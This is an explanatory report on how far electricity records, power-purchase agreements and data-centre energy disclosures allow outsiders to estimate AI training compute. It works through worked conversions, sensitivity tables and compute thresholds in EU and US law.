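# What energy-use disclosure reveals about AI training compute

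## What are training compute and energy use, and who wants to infer one from the other?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to build one artificial intelligence (AI) model. These operations run on specialised chips in data centers, and each one uses a little electricity. That electricity use is recorded in contracts with power producers, utility bills, companies' energy reports and meter readings. Energy-use disclosure is the voluntary or legally required release of such records to the public or to an authority. Many leading developers do not publish the training compute of their newest models, so people outside those companies have a reason to try to estimate it from electricity use.

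### Counting operations

A modern AI model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips process an enormous amount of text, compare the model's predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjust the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. A training run is one continuous job of this kind. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question.

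Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers such as 3.7 and 0.52. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of international limits on AI training, uses the two units this way. Writers often abbreviate the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOPs, the plural of FLOP.

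Nvidia's H100, the chip much of this literature uses as a reference, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. A person doing one calculation per second would need about 32 million years to match one second of its work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, gives two examples of training compute. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes around a week on 16 H100s. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three hundred times as much.

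The one-week figure is optimistic. It works out at about 10^15 FLOP/s for each chip, which is the H100's whole 16-bit peak, and real jobs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. At a utilisation of 40%, the same week's work would take two and a half weeks. (Training in coarser 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is twice as high, would bring the estimate back within reach.)

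Inference takes little compute per answer, but the total over many answers can exceed that of a large training run. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each word fragment it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 500 fragments, which would take one H100 a tenth of a second at peak speed. A billion such answers a day would use 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, more than three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

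### Power, energy and what reaches the chips

Power is the rate of electricity use, and energy is the total used over time. A 2-kilowatt heater that runs for three hours uses 6 kilowatt-hours of energy. Data center power is usually given in megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts) and energy in megawatt-hours (MWh). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might find undeclared AI chips, allows about 10 MW for a facility with 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. A site that draws a steady 10 MW uses 7,200 MWh in a 30-day month.

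Facility power is the power drawn by the whole site, including cooling, transformer losses and lighting, while IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility energy divided by IT energy, so it can't be less than 1. If a site draws 12 MW and 10 MW reaches the computing equipment, its PUE is 1.2.

A chip's rated power is the maximum draw its maker specifies. For the server version of the H100, that is 700 watts, about as much as a small microwave oven. The chip's average draw over a real job is usually lower, but the processors, memory, fans and network equipment around it also use power. Koopmanschap and Barten's one-kilowatt figure allows for this equipment.

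### Four things an outsider may want to learn

An outsider may want to know the computing capacity of the 10 MW site, which is the maximum rate at which its equipment could compute. Capacity is measured in FLOP/s or in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match it), and it stays the same if half the machines sit idle. The outsider may instead want to know the total computing the site did over a period, such as a year, which depends on how many hours the chips ran and how heavily they were used.

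The compute of one training run differs from either. A run might use a third of a site's chips for six weeks while the rest serve users, or it might be spread over several sites, so that no single site's total includes all of it. Some people only need to know whether training is happening at all, such as an inspector under an agreement that bans training above a certain size.

Success with one of these four does not ensure success with the others. A steady load of 10 MW is visible in a utility's records, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospital campuses, and cryptocurrency mines also draw loads like this. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The size of a load therefore cannot establish that a site does AI work, let alone training. In the RAND working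 paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call it "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining how it is used. The following sections address each of the four separately.

### Who the outsiders are

Researchers and the public want to know how fast AI is growing and who owns the hardware for it. Most of the research so far concerns capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but that the facilities in its data center catalogue house only 15% of the chips. The catalogue includes only large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Electricity records might also help locate chips whose owners are already known.

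Competitors would want to know the size of a rival's training run because it hints at how capable the next model will be and when it will arrive. It is less clear how much they would gain from rougher figures. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of which chips a developer owns less directly useful to competitors or adversaries than declarations of how it uses them, which would include model weights (the trained parameters) and algorithms, its most valuable secrets. An energy figure seems closer to a declaration of ownership. But Baker and colleagues make this judgement in a footnote and don't test what a well-informed rival could do with the numbers.

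Regulators want to know how much compute particular training runs use because several laws impose duties based on that amount. They currently rely on developers' reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical means of enforcement, finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported training compute is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Energy records kept by a third party, such as a utility, would provide a rough cross-check.

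Foreign governments want intelligence about rivals' AI programmes, for which knowing their capacity may be enough, and they want to check compliance with agreements. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust that others are doing the same. The draft treaty that supplied the training figures above would ban training runs over 10^24 FLOP and monitor those over 10^22 FLOP. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would set the ban as high as 10^27 FLOP. Five of the eight proposals they compare include monitoring power consumption to find hidden facilities.

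Baker and colleagues are less keen on electricity as the main thing to count. They expect that inspectors could account for the work of AI chips less intrusively than for a country's power, because the chips have far fewer uses than electricity. In their scheme, power meters beside the chips in known data centers help to check that the declared work covers all the work done.

### Training compute in law

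A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a law places duties on a model's developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts, describes thresholds as a standard way of deciding whom a regulation covers, but acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute as a proxy for the capabilities and risks that lawmakers care about. Authorities can apply a compute threshold before a run starts, and it burdens few firms because only a handful can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year.

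The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the main laws. Under Article 51 a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, within two weeks, as the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, and must assess and reduce the risks. (A lower mark of 10^23, in the European Commission's guidance, helps to settle whether a model counts as general-purpose in the first place.)

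The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission may amend it. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at MLex, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models expected to pass 10^25 in the following months, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

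The EU's measure of training compute leaves out some work that uses electricity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments, exploratory research and safety evaluations do not count. Providers may estimate the total from their chips' usage or from the model's design, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%, so an outside estimate can be useful without being exact. But an estimate based on all the electricity a developer used up to the day of release would overstate the legal figure.

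In the United States, the threshold for training compute is 10^26 FLOP. It entered federal policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained with more than that. For computing clusters with fast internal networks, it also set a capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. No federal duty now depends on either figure. A more recent order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and leaves the compute level to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

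Laws in three states still define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

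Congress could still override these laws. In the year to late November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI rules were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pending FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. In early December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law.

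All of these thresholds concern training. *Beyond Training* (2026) objects that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that uses more compute at inference, by sampling many answers or reasoning at greater length. If that is right, even an accurate estimate of training compute will become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

### From electricity to one model

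Estimating a training run's compute from an electricity record takes several steps, each with its own unknowns. The outsider subtracts the energy used for cooling and other overheads, then divides the remaining IT energy by the power draw per chip to get chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). At a kilowatt per chip, 7,200 MWh of IT energy is about 7.2 million chip-hours. To convert chip-hours into operations, the outsider needs to know which chips the site has and what utilisation they reach. The result is the total for the site, and one model's training is some share of that. The rest went to answering users, to experiments or to other models, and the run may also have used other sites.

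## How is an energy figure converted into computing operations?

A single formula combines the steps from an electricity record to a number of operations:

operations = facility energy ÷ (PUE × overhead) × peak operations per joule × utilisation

The result covers all the site's computing in the period, so it is an upper limit for one model's training there.

Overhead is the power of a whole server, sometimes including its share of the network, divided by the rated power of its AI chips. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), and the chips account for 5.6 kW, so the overhead is 1.82. Peak operations per joule is the chip's top speed divided by its rated power, because a watt is one joule per second. An H100 reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers at 700 watts, or about 1.41 trillion operations per joule.

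The chip's rated power cancels out of the formula because it appears in both the overhead and the operations per joule. The result depends instead on how many watts the IT equipment draws per chip. At its rated 10.2 kW, a server draws 1,275 watts per chip.

### A 100 MW site over 100 days

Suppose a site draws 100 MW on average for 100 days. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, put the largest training runs of the time at 100 to 150 MW, and many of them lasted close to 100 days.

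The site draws 100 MW for 2,400 hours, which is 240 gigawatt-hours (GWh). With a PUE of 1.2, 200 GWh reaches the computing equipment. Dividing by the overhead of 1.82 leaves about 110 GWh for the chips, or 4.0×10^14 joules. At 1.41×10^12 operations per joule, the chips could have done 5.6×10^26 operations. At a utilisation of 35%, they did about 2×10^26.

The same calculation can be expressed in chips. Cooling leaves 83 MW for computing, enough to power about 65,000 H100s at 1,275 watts each. Together they run for 157 million chip-hours.

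These assumptions give about 8×10^20 operations per megawatt-hour. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP then corresponds to about 12 GWh, which the 100 MW site uses in five days and the 10 MW site of the previous section in seven weeks. The American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 123 GWh, which the 100 MW site uses in 51 days.

To estimate capacity, an outsider leaves out time and utilisation. If 100 MW is the site's full load, 65,000 H100s can compute at 6.5×10^19 FLOP/s. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) list xAI's Colossus in Memphis as the largest AI supercomputer they found in operation in March 2025. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips, 2.0×10^20 FLOP/s and about 300 MW, which is 6.7×10^19 FLOP/s per 100 MW. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated most of the power figures in their dataset from chip ratings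 in much the same way.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at the values above.

| Input | Value in the example | Changed to | Estimate (10^26 FLOP) | Ratio to the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 3.9 | 2.00 |
| Chip | H100 | B200 (one generation newer) | 3.2 | 1.62 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 50% | 2.8 | 1.43 |
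| Utilisation | 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Server power | 10.2 kW (rated) | 7.92 kW (measured in training) | 2.5 | 1.29 |
| Idle machines | none | half | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| Non-AI equipment | none | 20% of IT energy | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Overhead | 1.82 | 2.03 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.09 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.86 |

The estimate depends most on the number format and the utilisation, each of which can change it by a factor of two across plausible values. The choice of chip changes it by a factor of 1.6. PUE, the input that operators publish most readily, changes it by a factor of less than 1.3 across its range.

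Errors in several inputs multiply. A figure of 240 GWh corresponds to 1.2×10^26 FLOP on H100s with a PUE of 1.4, 25% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, but to 9.9×10^26 FLOP on B200s with a PUE of 1.1, 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers. An outsider who knows only the energy use is therefore uncertain about the computation by a factor of about eight, before allowing for idle machines and non-AI equipment.

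### Chip type and the efficiency trend

Newer chips perform more operations per joule. EPRI estimates that Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024, is about 62% more efficient than the H100, though its own component figures (127% more speed for 42% more power) imply about 60%. If overhead stays the same, the energy a site uses to perform 2×10^26 operations with H100s would be enough for 3.2×10^26 with B200s. EPRI considers it unclear whether overhead will change with newer chips.

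Researchers disagree somewhat about how fast efficiency improves. EPRI cites gains of 26% a year across 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, and 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019. The estimate from 47 chips is firmer, but the one from nine may better describe the chips that large developers buy. Pilz and colleagues measured whole supercomputers, including cooling, and found that 16-bit operations per watt rose 34% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 43%. For 8-bit operations, which they could track only from mid-2021, the rise was 26% a year. Almost all of the gain came from new chips, while improvements in cooling and power supply added less than 5% a year.

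In its dataset of GPU clusters, Epoch AI estimates the speed of planned systems whose chips do not exist yet by assuming that operations per megawatt-hour grow by a factor of 1.26 a year. At that rate they double in three years. At 1.34 they grow by a factor of 2.4, and at 1.40 by a factor of 2.7. The choice of trend alone therefore makes a forecast for a site opening in three years uncertain by about a third. The trend also smooths over jumps, because efficiency rises when a new chip generation arrives and stays flat until the next one.

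For existing sites, the main problem is not knowing how old the chips are. If an outsider assumes H100s but the chips are on average two years older, and efficiency improves by a factor of 1.26 a year, the estimate will be 1.6 times too high. A large operator is also likely to have several generations of chips at once. For some chips, even knowing the exact model is not enough, because Pilz and colleagues could not find the rated power of Google's TPU v5p or of some Chinese chips.

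### Counting in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers

The H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit numbers at the same rated power, so the number format changes the operations per joule. Training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats in the late 2010s and now seems to be moving towards 8-bit. EPRI notes that DeepSeek and Nvidia have already trained models at least partly in 8-bit numbers.

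An outsider who assumes 16-bit operations when the site used 8-bit could therefore be off by up to a factor of two. Real runs mix formats, and EPRI doubts that the full doubling will appear in practice, because shorter numbers may harm training or lower utilisation. Pilz and colleagues say developers seldom report which formats they used. Epoch AI's database of models records training compute without regard to format.

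The choice of number format also affects measures of capacity. Pilz and colleagues credit the Chinese systems in their dataset with 1.9×10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 190,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, but list them as 110,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is lower because it rates each chip in the shortest format the chip supports. A chip with no 8-bit mode is compared with the H100's faster 8-bit rate, so it counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. Two estimates in H100-equivalents are comparable only if both use the same format.

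### Overhead and PUE

Epoch AI's researchers have used different overhead multipliers. The notes to the GPU-cluster dataset use 1.82, which is the rated power of an eight-chip server divided by the combined rated power of its chips. Pilz and colleagues, three of whom worked at Epoch AI, cite the same server specification but use 2.03, which allows more power for network switches and storage outside the server. Both sources then multiply by PUE.

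Epoch AI separately estimated that running all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5, a figure that already includes cooling and power distribution. The multiplier comes from a data center built around Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 newer chips.

The multipliers can be compared once they all cover the whole facility. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.1, the value Pilz and colleagues use for AI data centers in 2025, raises 1.82 to 2.0 and 2.03 to 2.2. EPRI's figure for large clusters, about 1,500 watts of site power per 700-watt H100, gives 2.1. The multipliers therefore range from 2.0 to 2.5, and the 240 GWh example would give 2.1×10^26 FLOP at 2.0 and 1.7×10^26 FLOP at 2.5. This error is modest compared with those from the number format or utilisation.

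A worse mistake is to divide by 2.5 and then by PUE, which counts the cooling twice. With a PUE of 1.2, this lowers the estimate to 1.4×10^26.

Some cooling happens inside the server. Nvidia's eight-chip server contains 12 fan modules, which operators meter as computing equipment because they sit behind the server's plug (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*). If an operator switches to liquid cooling, part of that work moves to pumps in the building. The server's overhead then goes down and the PUE may go up without any change in the computing, so an outsider should take server overhead and PUE from the same site where possible.

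PUE varies little among modern AI sites. EPRI gives 1.1 to 1.3 for large ones, and Google claims an average of 1.1 for its own. Pilz and colleagues derived their yearly series from the national average for all data centers. A US government-commissioned study put specialised AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below that average, and Pilz and colleagues subtracted the same 0.29 from the average for each of the other years.

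### Rated power against measured power

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured how far a working server's power draw stays below its rating. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, they recorded the draw of one air-cooled server with eight H100s at the rack's power strips. The rack door had a chilled-water heat exchanger.

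The experiments included two runs of an image classifier (ResNet) with different batch sizes, the batch size being the number of examples the server processes at once. They also included training Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter language model, to answer questions about pictures, and stress tests that kept the chips, and in one case the ordinary processors too, as busy as possible.

| Workload | Median server power (kW) | Share of rated 10.2 kW | Duration | Energy (kWh) |
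|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% | – | – |
| ResNet, batches of 512 | 4.68 | 46% | 26.8 hours | 123 |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 | 61% | 5.3 hours | 30 |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 | 78% | 8 hours | 62 |
| Stress test, AI chips only | 7.97 | 78% | 1 hour | 8 |
| Stress test, all processors | 8.43 | 83% | 1.3 hours | 10.5 |

Even the most demanding test peaked at 8.48 kW, well under the rating. The parts around the AI chips probably accounted for the gap. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that H100s on Kestrel, a US national laboratory's supercomputer, each drew about 695 of their rated 700 watts during a heavy linear-algebra benchmark. The chips can nearly reach their rating, but the fans, memory and ordinary processors seldom all reach theirs at once.

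Latif and colleagues tested a single server, while large runs use thousands. In a follow-up, Newkirk and colleagues added public benchmark data from a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, with up to 64 servers (512 chips) on one job. The average power draw was similar, at 7.67 kW per server for a benchmark based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 64 servers, compared with 7.79 kW for the Llama job at Brookhaven. No workload averaged more than 76% of the server's rated power. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that commercial runs are far larger and may behave differently.

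One study tested how well shortcuts predict the energy of a job whose hardware and duration are known. Multiplying the server's rated power by the hours missed the measured energy by 37% on average, and using only the chips' rated power missed by 27%. The study's own model missed by about 11%. It adds the idle power draw to a term that rises with the computing load and then levels off, but it needs the AI model's size and settings as inputs, which outsiders often don't have.

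Using rated power overestimates energy when the number of chips is known, and underestimates compute when the energy is known. For 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, Newkirk and colleagues' model gives 49 GWh, while rated power gives 68 GWh. An outsider who saw 49 GWh on the meter and assumed rated power would infer about 14,400 chips instead of 20,000. In the 240 GWh example, replacing 10.2 kW with the Brookhaven median of 7.92 kW raises the estimate from 2.0×10^26 to 2.5×10^26 FLOP.

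That correction is probably a little too large, because the Brookhaven server had no cluster network to power. Still, it suggests that the example's main result is more likely too low than too high. The measured draw is 990 watts per H100, so Koopmanschap and Barten's allowance of one kilowatt per chip covers the server but leaves almost nothing for cooling.

Rated power is the better choice when the starting figure is a site's maximum connection rather than its metered use, because operators size their electrical equipment for rated power. Brookhaven's racks were designed around the rated maximum, with about 27% to spare.

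### Idle machines and other loads

An idle chip still draws some power. On Kestrel, each idle H100 used 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its rating. Power use in the rest of the server falls less at idle, because the fans, memory and processors keep running. At Brookhaven, the whole idle machine drew 1.86 kW, almost a quarter of its draw in training.

Idle servers distort an estimate of total computing less than they distort an estimate of capacity. If half of a site's servers train while the other half sit idle, the idle half uses 19% of the IT energy, so an outsider who treats all the energy as training energy overestimates the compute by 23%. The average draw per server falls to 4.9 kW, so an outsider who assumes 7.92 kW would undercount the servers by 38%.

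Equipment that does no AI work can be a much larger source of error at some sites. A purpose-built AI campus may have little of it, but at other sites it can use most of the electricity. EPRI cites estimates by RAND and the International Energy Agency that servers with AI chips used about 15% of the electricity that data centers consumed worldwide in 2024. Applying the formula to a typical data center of that year as though all of it did AI work would overestimate its computing operations by a factor of more than six, a larger error than any single row of the table accounts for. So the formula suits only sites already known to do AI work.

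### Utilisation

Utilisation is the hardest input to estimate. EPRI estimates that most large training runs achieve 30 to 40% of the chips' peak performance. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% when calculating how large a computer each known run needed. EPRI found no clear trend over time. Better engineering raises utilisation, but chips in larger clusters may wait longer for data.

Utilisation also depends on the hardware and software. Pilz and colleagues note that a cluster with a weak network trains more slowly than its peak speed implies. They also cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X is less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite a higher peak, because its software is less mature. So an outsider who learns that a site uses an unfamiliar chip can better estimate its peak operations per joule, but will be less certain about its utilisation.

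Electricity data give little help in estimating how many operations AI chips complete. EPRI expects higher utilisation to raise power use only slightly, since one source it cites already puts the average draw of AI servers at around 70% of their rating. At Brookhaven, the Llama job and the stress test on the AI chips drew almost the same power, 7.92 and 7.97 kW. The monitoring software there showed the chips 93% busy during the Llama job, but that figure measures the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all, not how many operations it completes in that time.

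*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compared power with utilisation, measured as MFU, in nearly 3,000 runs on six Nvidia and AMD chips. Power rose linearly with utilisation as long as arithmetic, not memory, limited the speed. Under that condition, someone who knew the power per chip could in principle work out the utilisation.

But each combination of chip, number format and batch size had its own line, and the chip's power draw doesn't show which line applies. In the two Brookhaven runs, the image classifier went through the same data the same number of times, but used four times as much energy with small batches as with larger ones. The relation also holds only for training limited by arithmetic. Inference is usually limited by memory access, so the relation would not fit a site that trains models and serves users at the same time.

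### Which errors further disclosure would remove

If an operator published a site's PUE, or separate meter readings for its computing equipment, outsiders would no longer have to estimate the site's overhead. A company-wide average PUE would help less, because sites differ in climate and cooling. Disclosing which chips a site has would remove a larger error, and disclosing how many would help even more, because capacity could be calculated without electricity data. The energy figure would then indicate how heavily the chips were used, since a site that draws well below what its chips use in training must have left some of them idle or lightly loaded. Separate energy figures for the halls that hold AI servers would exclude the non-AI load.

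In the 240 GWh example, knowing that the site has H100s and a PUE of 1.2 narrows the range from 1.2–9.9×10^26 FLOP to 1.4–5.6×10^26. The number format and the utilisation each account for a factor of two in the remaining range. Neither is an electrical quantity, and both can change from one job to the next on the same machines. The operator could take them from its job records, but a developer willing to share those records could state the training compute directly.

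Even if the developer also disclosed the format, utilisation could be anywhere between 25% and 50%, so the true figure could be from 29% below the central estimate to 43% above it. Only the upper end exceeds the 30% error that the European Commission accepts from developers.

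## What do power-purchase agreements show about AI training?

A power-purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract between a power plant's owner and a buyer of its output. Technology companies often announce these deals years before the electricity flows, so they are among the earliest public signs of how much computing a company plans. Companies state the size of the deals in megawatts, the unit also used for a data center's load, but how closely the two figures match depends on what the buyer is paying for.

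### Physical, virtual and on-site contracts

Under a physical PPA, the plant supplies electricity to the buyer. EPA, the US environmental regulator, says these contracts usually last 10 to 20 years and set the delivery schedule, the payment terms and the penalties for under-delivery. The plant may be on the buyer's land, or the grid may carry the power from elsewhere in the same market. Power carried by the grid mixes with everyone else's, and the seller only has to put in as much as the buyer takes out. Companies can generally sign physical PPAs only in competitive electricity markets. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2024) describes a variant, the sleeved PPA, in which a utility acts as intermediary, takes on the price risk and charges the buyer a fixed price.

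In a virtual (or financial) PPA, the plant delivers no electricity to the buyer, which gets its power separately, usually from a local utility. Instead, the two sides agree on a price, say $50 per megawatt-hour. When the plant sells its power on the open market for $40, the buyer pays it the missing $10, and when the market price is $60, the plant pays the buyer $10. EPA describes the contract as a hedge that steadies the buyer's costs and gives the developer predictable revenue. Because the buyer receives no power from the plant, the two can be in different markets, so a company could sign for a wind farm in Texas and run its data centers in Virginia.

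With co-located supply, by contrast, the data center connects directly to the plant, so the site uses all the power that passes through the connection. The size of the connection limits how much the site can take.

Many buyers also want to claim that they run on clean electricity. Under annual matching, a company compares the clean energy it bought in a year with the energy it used. A solar farm rated at 1,000 MW with a capacity factor of 25% (its average output as a share of its maximum) produces 250 MW on average. Over a year it offsets a data center that draws a steady 250 MW, although it produces nothing at night. Hourly matching requires clean generation in the same hour as the use. Constellation, an American power producer, signed an hourly matching agreement with Microsoft in 2023 for a data center in Boydton, Virginia. Nuclear power covers up to 35% of the site's use, and wind and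 solar purchases cover most of the rest. Outsiders could trace a site's load through the day from hourly records, but they can calculate it from a percentage only if the underlying megawatt-hours are also public.

### Where the terms become public

Most of what outsiders know comes from press releases, in which the parties choose what to include. Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*, from November 2026, identifies the buyer only as "an investment grade counterparty" in PJM, the grid region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. The buyer could be a data center company, a utility or a trader. The contract is for capacity, so the buyer pays for a plant to be available when the grid is short, and the contract need not transfer any energy.

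Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose contracts that matter to their investors, though they may black out some commercially sensitive terms. For power contracts, this duty falls mainly on the seller. Talen expects the capacity sale and its contract with Amazon to bring the contracted share of its gross margin to 40% through 2036. For Amazon, one power contract is a minor expense.

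The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires power sellers to report wholesale contracts and sales every quarter, including buyers, quantities and prices. But a sale to the company that will use the power is a retail sale, and a virtual PPA is a financial contract, so neither would normally appear in these reports as a sale to the technology company. FERC also receives agreements on how plants connect to the grid, which can state how much load a plant may serve directly.

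State utility commissions hold the most detail, because a regulated utility that wants to build a plant for a customer must justify it to the commission. The application, expert testimony and objections go into a case file, called the docket, which has a public version.

### Why contracted megawatts differ from a data center's load

The number in a headline about a power-purchase agreement may be the plant's whole output, the buyer's share or only the capacity being added. The title of a Constellation (2026) press release on a 20-year deal with Amazon gives 190 MW, the capacity that the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland will gain. *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant* (Mirza, 2026) puts the existing plant at 1,790 MW. Neither number measures Amazon's power demand.

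Nameplate capacity, a plant's maximum output, also has to be converted to average output. The correction is small for nuclear plants, which in the United States run at about 90% of their maximum over a year, and large for wind and solar farms. Contracts for 1,000 MW of solar and 1,000 MW of nuclear add up to 2,000 MW of capacity but only about 1,150 MW of average output.

Power delivery often starts years after signing. McGuireWoods (2024), Constellation's law firm, expected the plant in the company's deal with Microsoft to be online by 2028. If the efficiency trends in the previous section continue, a megawatt in 2028 will support 2.5 to 3.8 times as much computing as in 2024. A 20-year contract will also outlast several generations of chips, so a site's computing capacity can grow severalfold while its contracted power stays the same.

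Companies also buy power to match the use of all their data centers or to meet climate targets, so their contracts can be far from any AI site. But a company can also run a large site on an ordinary utility tariff without signing any PPA. A company's total PPAs therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on its data centers' load, let alone on its AI load.

### Nuclear deals for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

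In September 2024 Constellation announced a 20-year contract with Microsoft that would pay for restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, now the Crane Clean Energy Center, which has a capacity of about 835 MW. Microsoft is buying the energy to help match the electricity use of its data centers on the PJM grid, and Constellation (2025) repeated the size, term and purpose in December 2025. At a 90% capacity factor the plant would average about 750 MW. A company that buys power to match its use has little reason to buy much more than it needs, so Microsoft probably expected its PJM data centers to average at least several hundred megawatts by the end of the decade. But those data centers also handle email, storage and other companies' software, and the deal doesn't show which site will use the power or whether any of them will train a model.

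Meta's contract for the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois is even weaker evidence about AI training. Constellation (2025) says the contract covers 1,121 MW for 20 years from June 2027. The plant will keep sending its power to the local grid, while Meta buys its clean-energy attributes, the right to count the power as clean. Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA*, a law firm's analysis, classifies the deal as a virtual PPA. The contract starts when an Illinois subsidy for the plant runs out, and the date is unrelated to a data center opening. Clinton already produces all the power except for a 30 MW upgrade.

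Applying the previous section's formula to this contract gives a meaningless result, because none of the energy has to reach a Meta data center. At a 90% capacity factor, Clinton would produce about 8.8 million MWh a year, enough for 7×10^27 FLOP on H100s, or 70 times the American states' compute threshold.

Amazon's contract with Talen originally had the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania supply a campus next door directly. According to the market-data company S&P Global, Amazon was to buy up to 960 MW this way, and the plant's connection agreement already allowed 300 MW of co-located load. In November 2024 FERC rejected an amendment that would have allowed more, Utility Dive reported. The 300 MW limit was useful to outsiders because it capped what one specific campus could draw from the plant. Under the previous section's assumptions, 300 MW could run about 200,000 H100s. The 960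 MW figure, more than three times as large, was only a plan.

In June 2025, Talen Energy (2025) announced a contract that replaced the co-located arrangement. It covers up to 1,920 MW through 2042 for the same campus and potentially other Amazon sites across Pennsylvania, with the full amount due by 2032 at the latest. Talen planned to move the campus to grid supply in spring 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*, Talen becomes Amazon's retail supplier and the local utility, PPL, delivers the power. Utility Dive reported that this structure does not need FERC's approval. The new contract's maximum is more than six times the old connection limit, but it is less informative about any single site because the power may be split among several.

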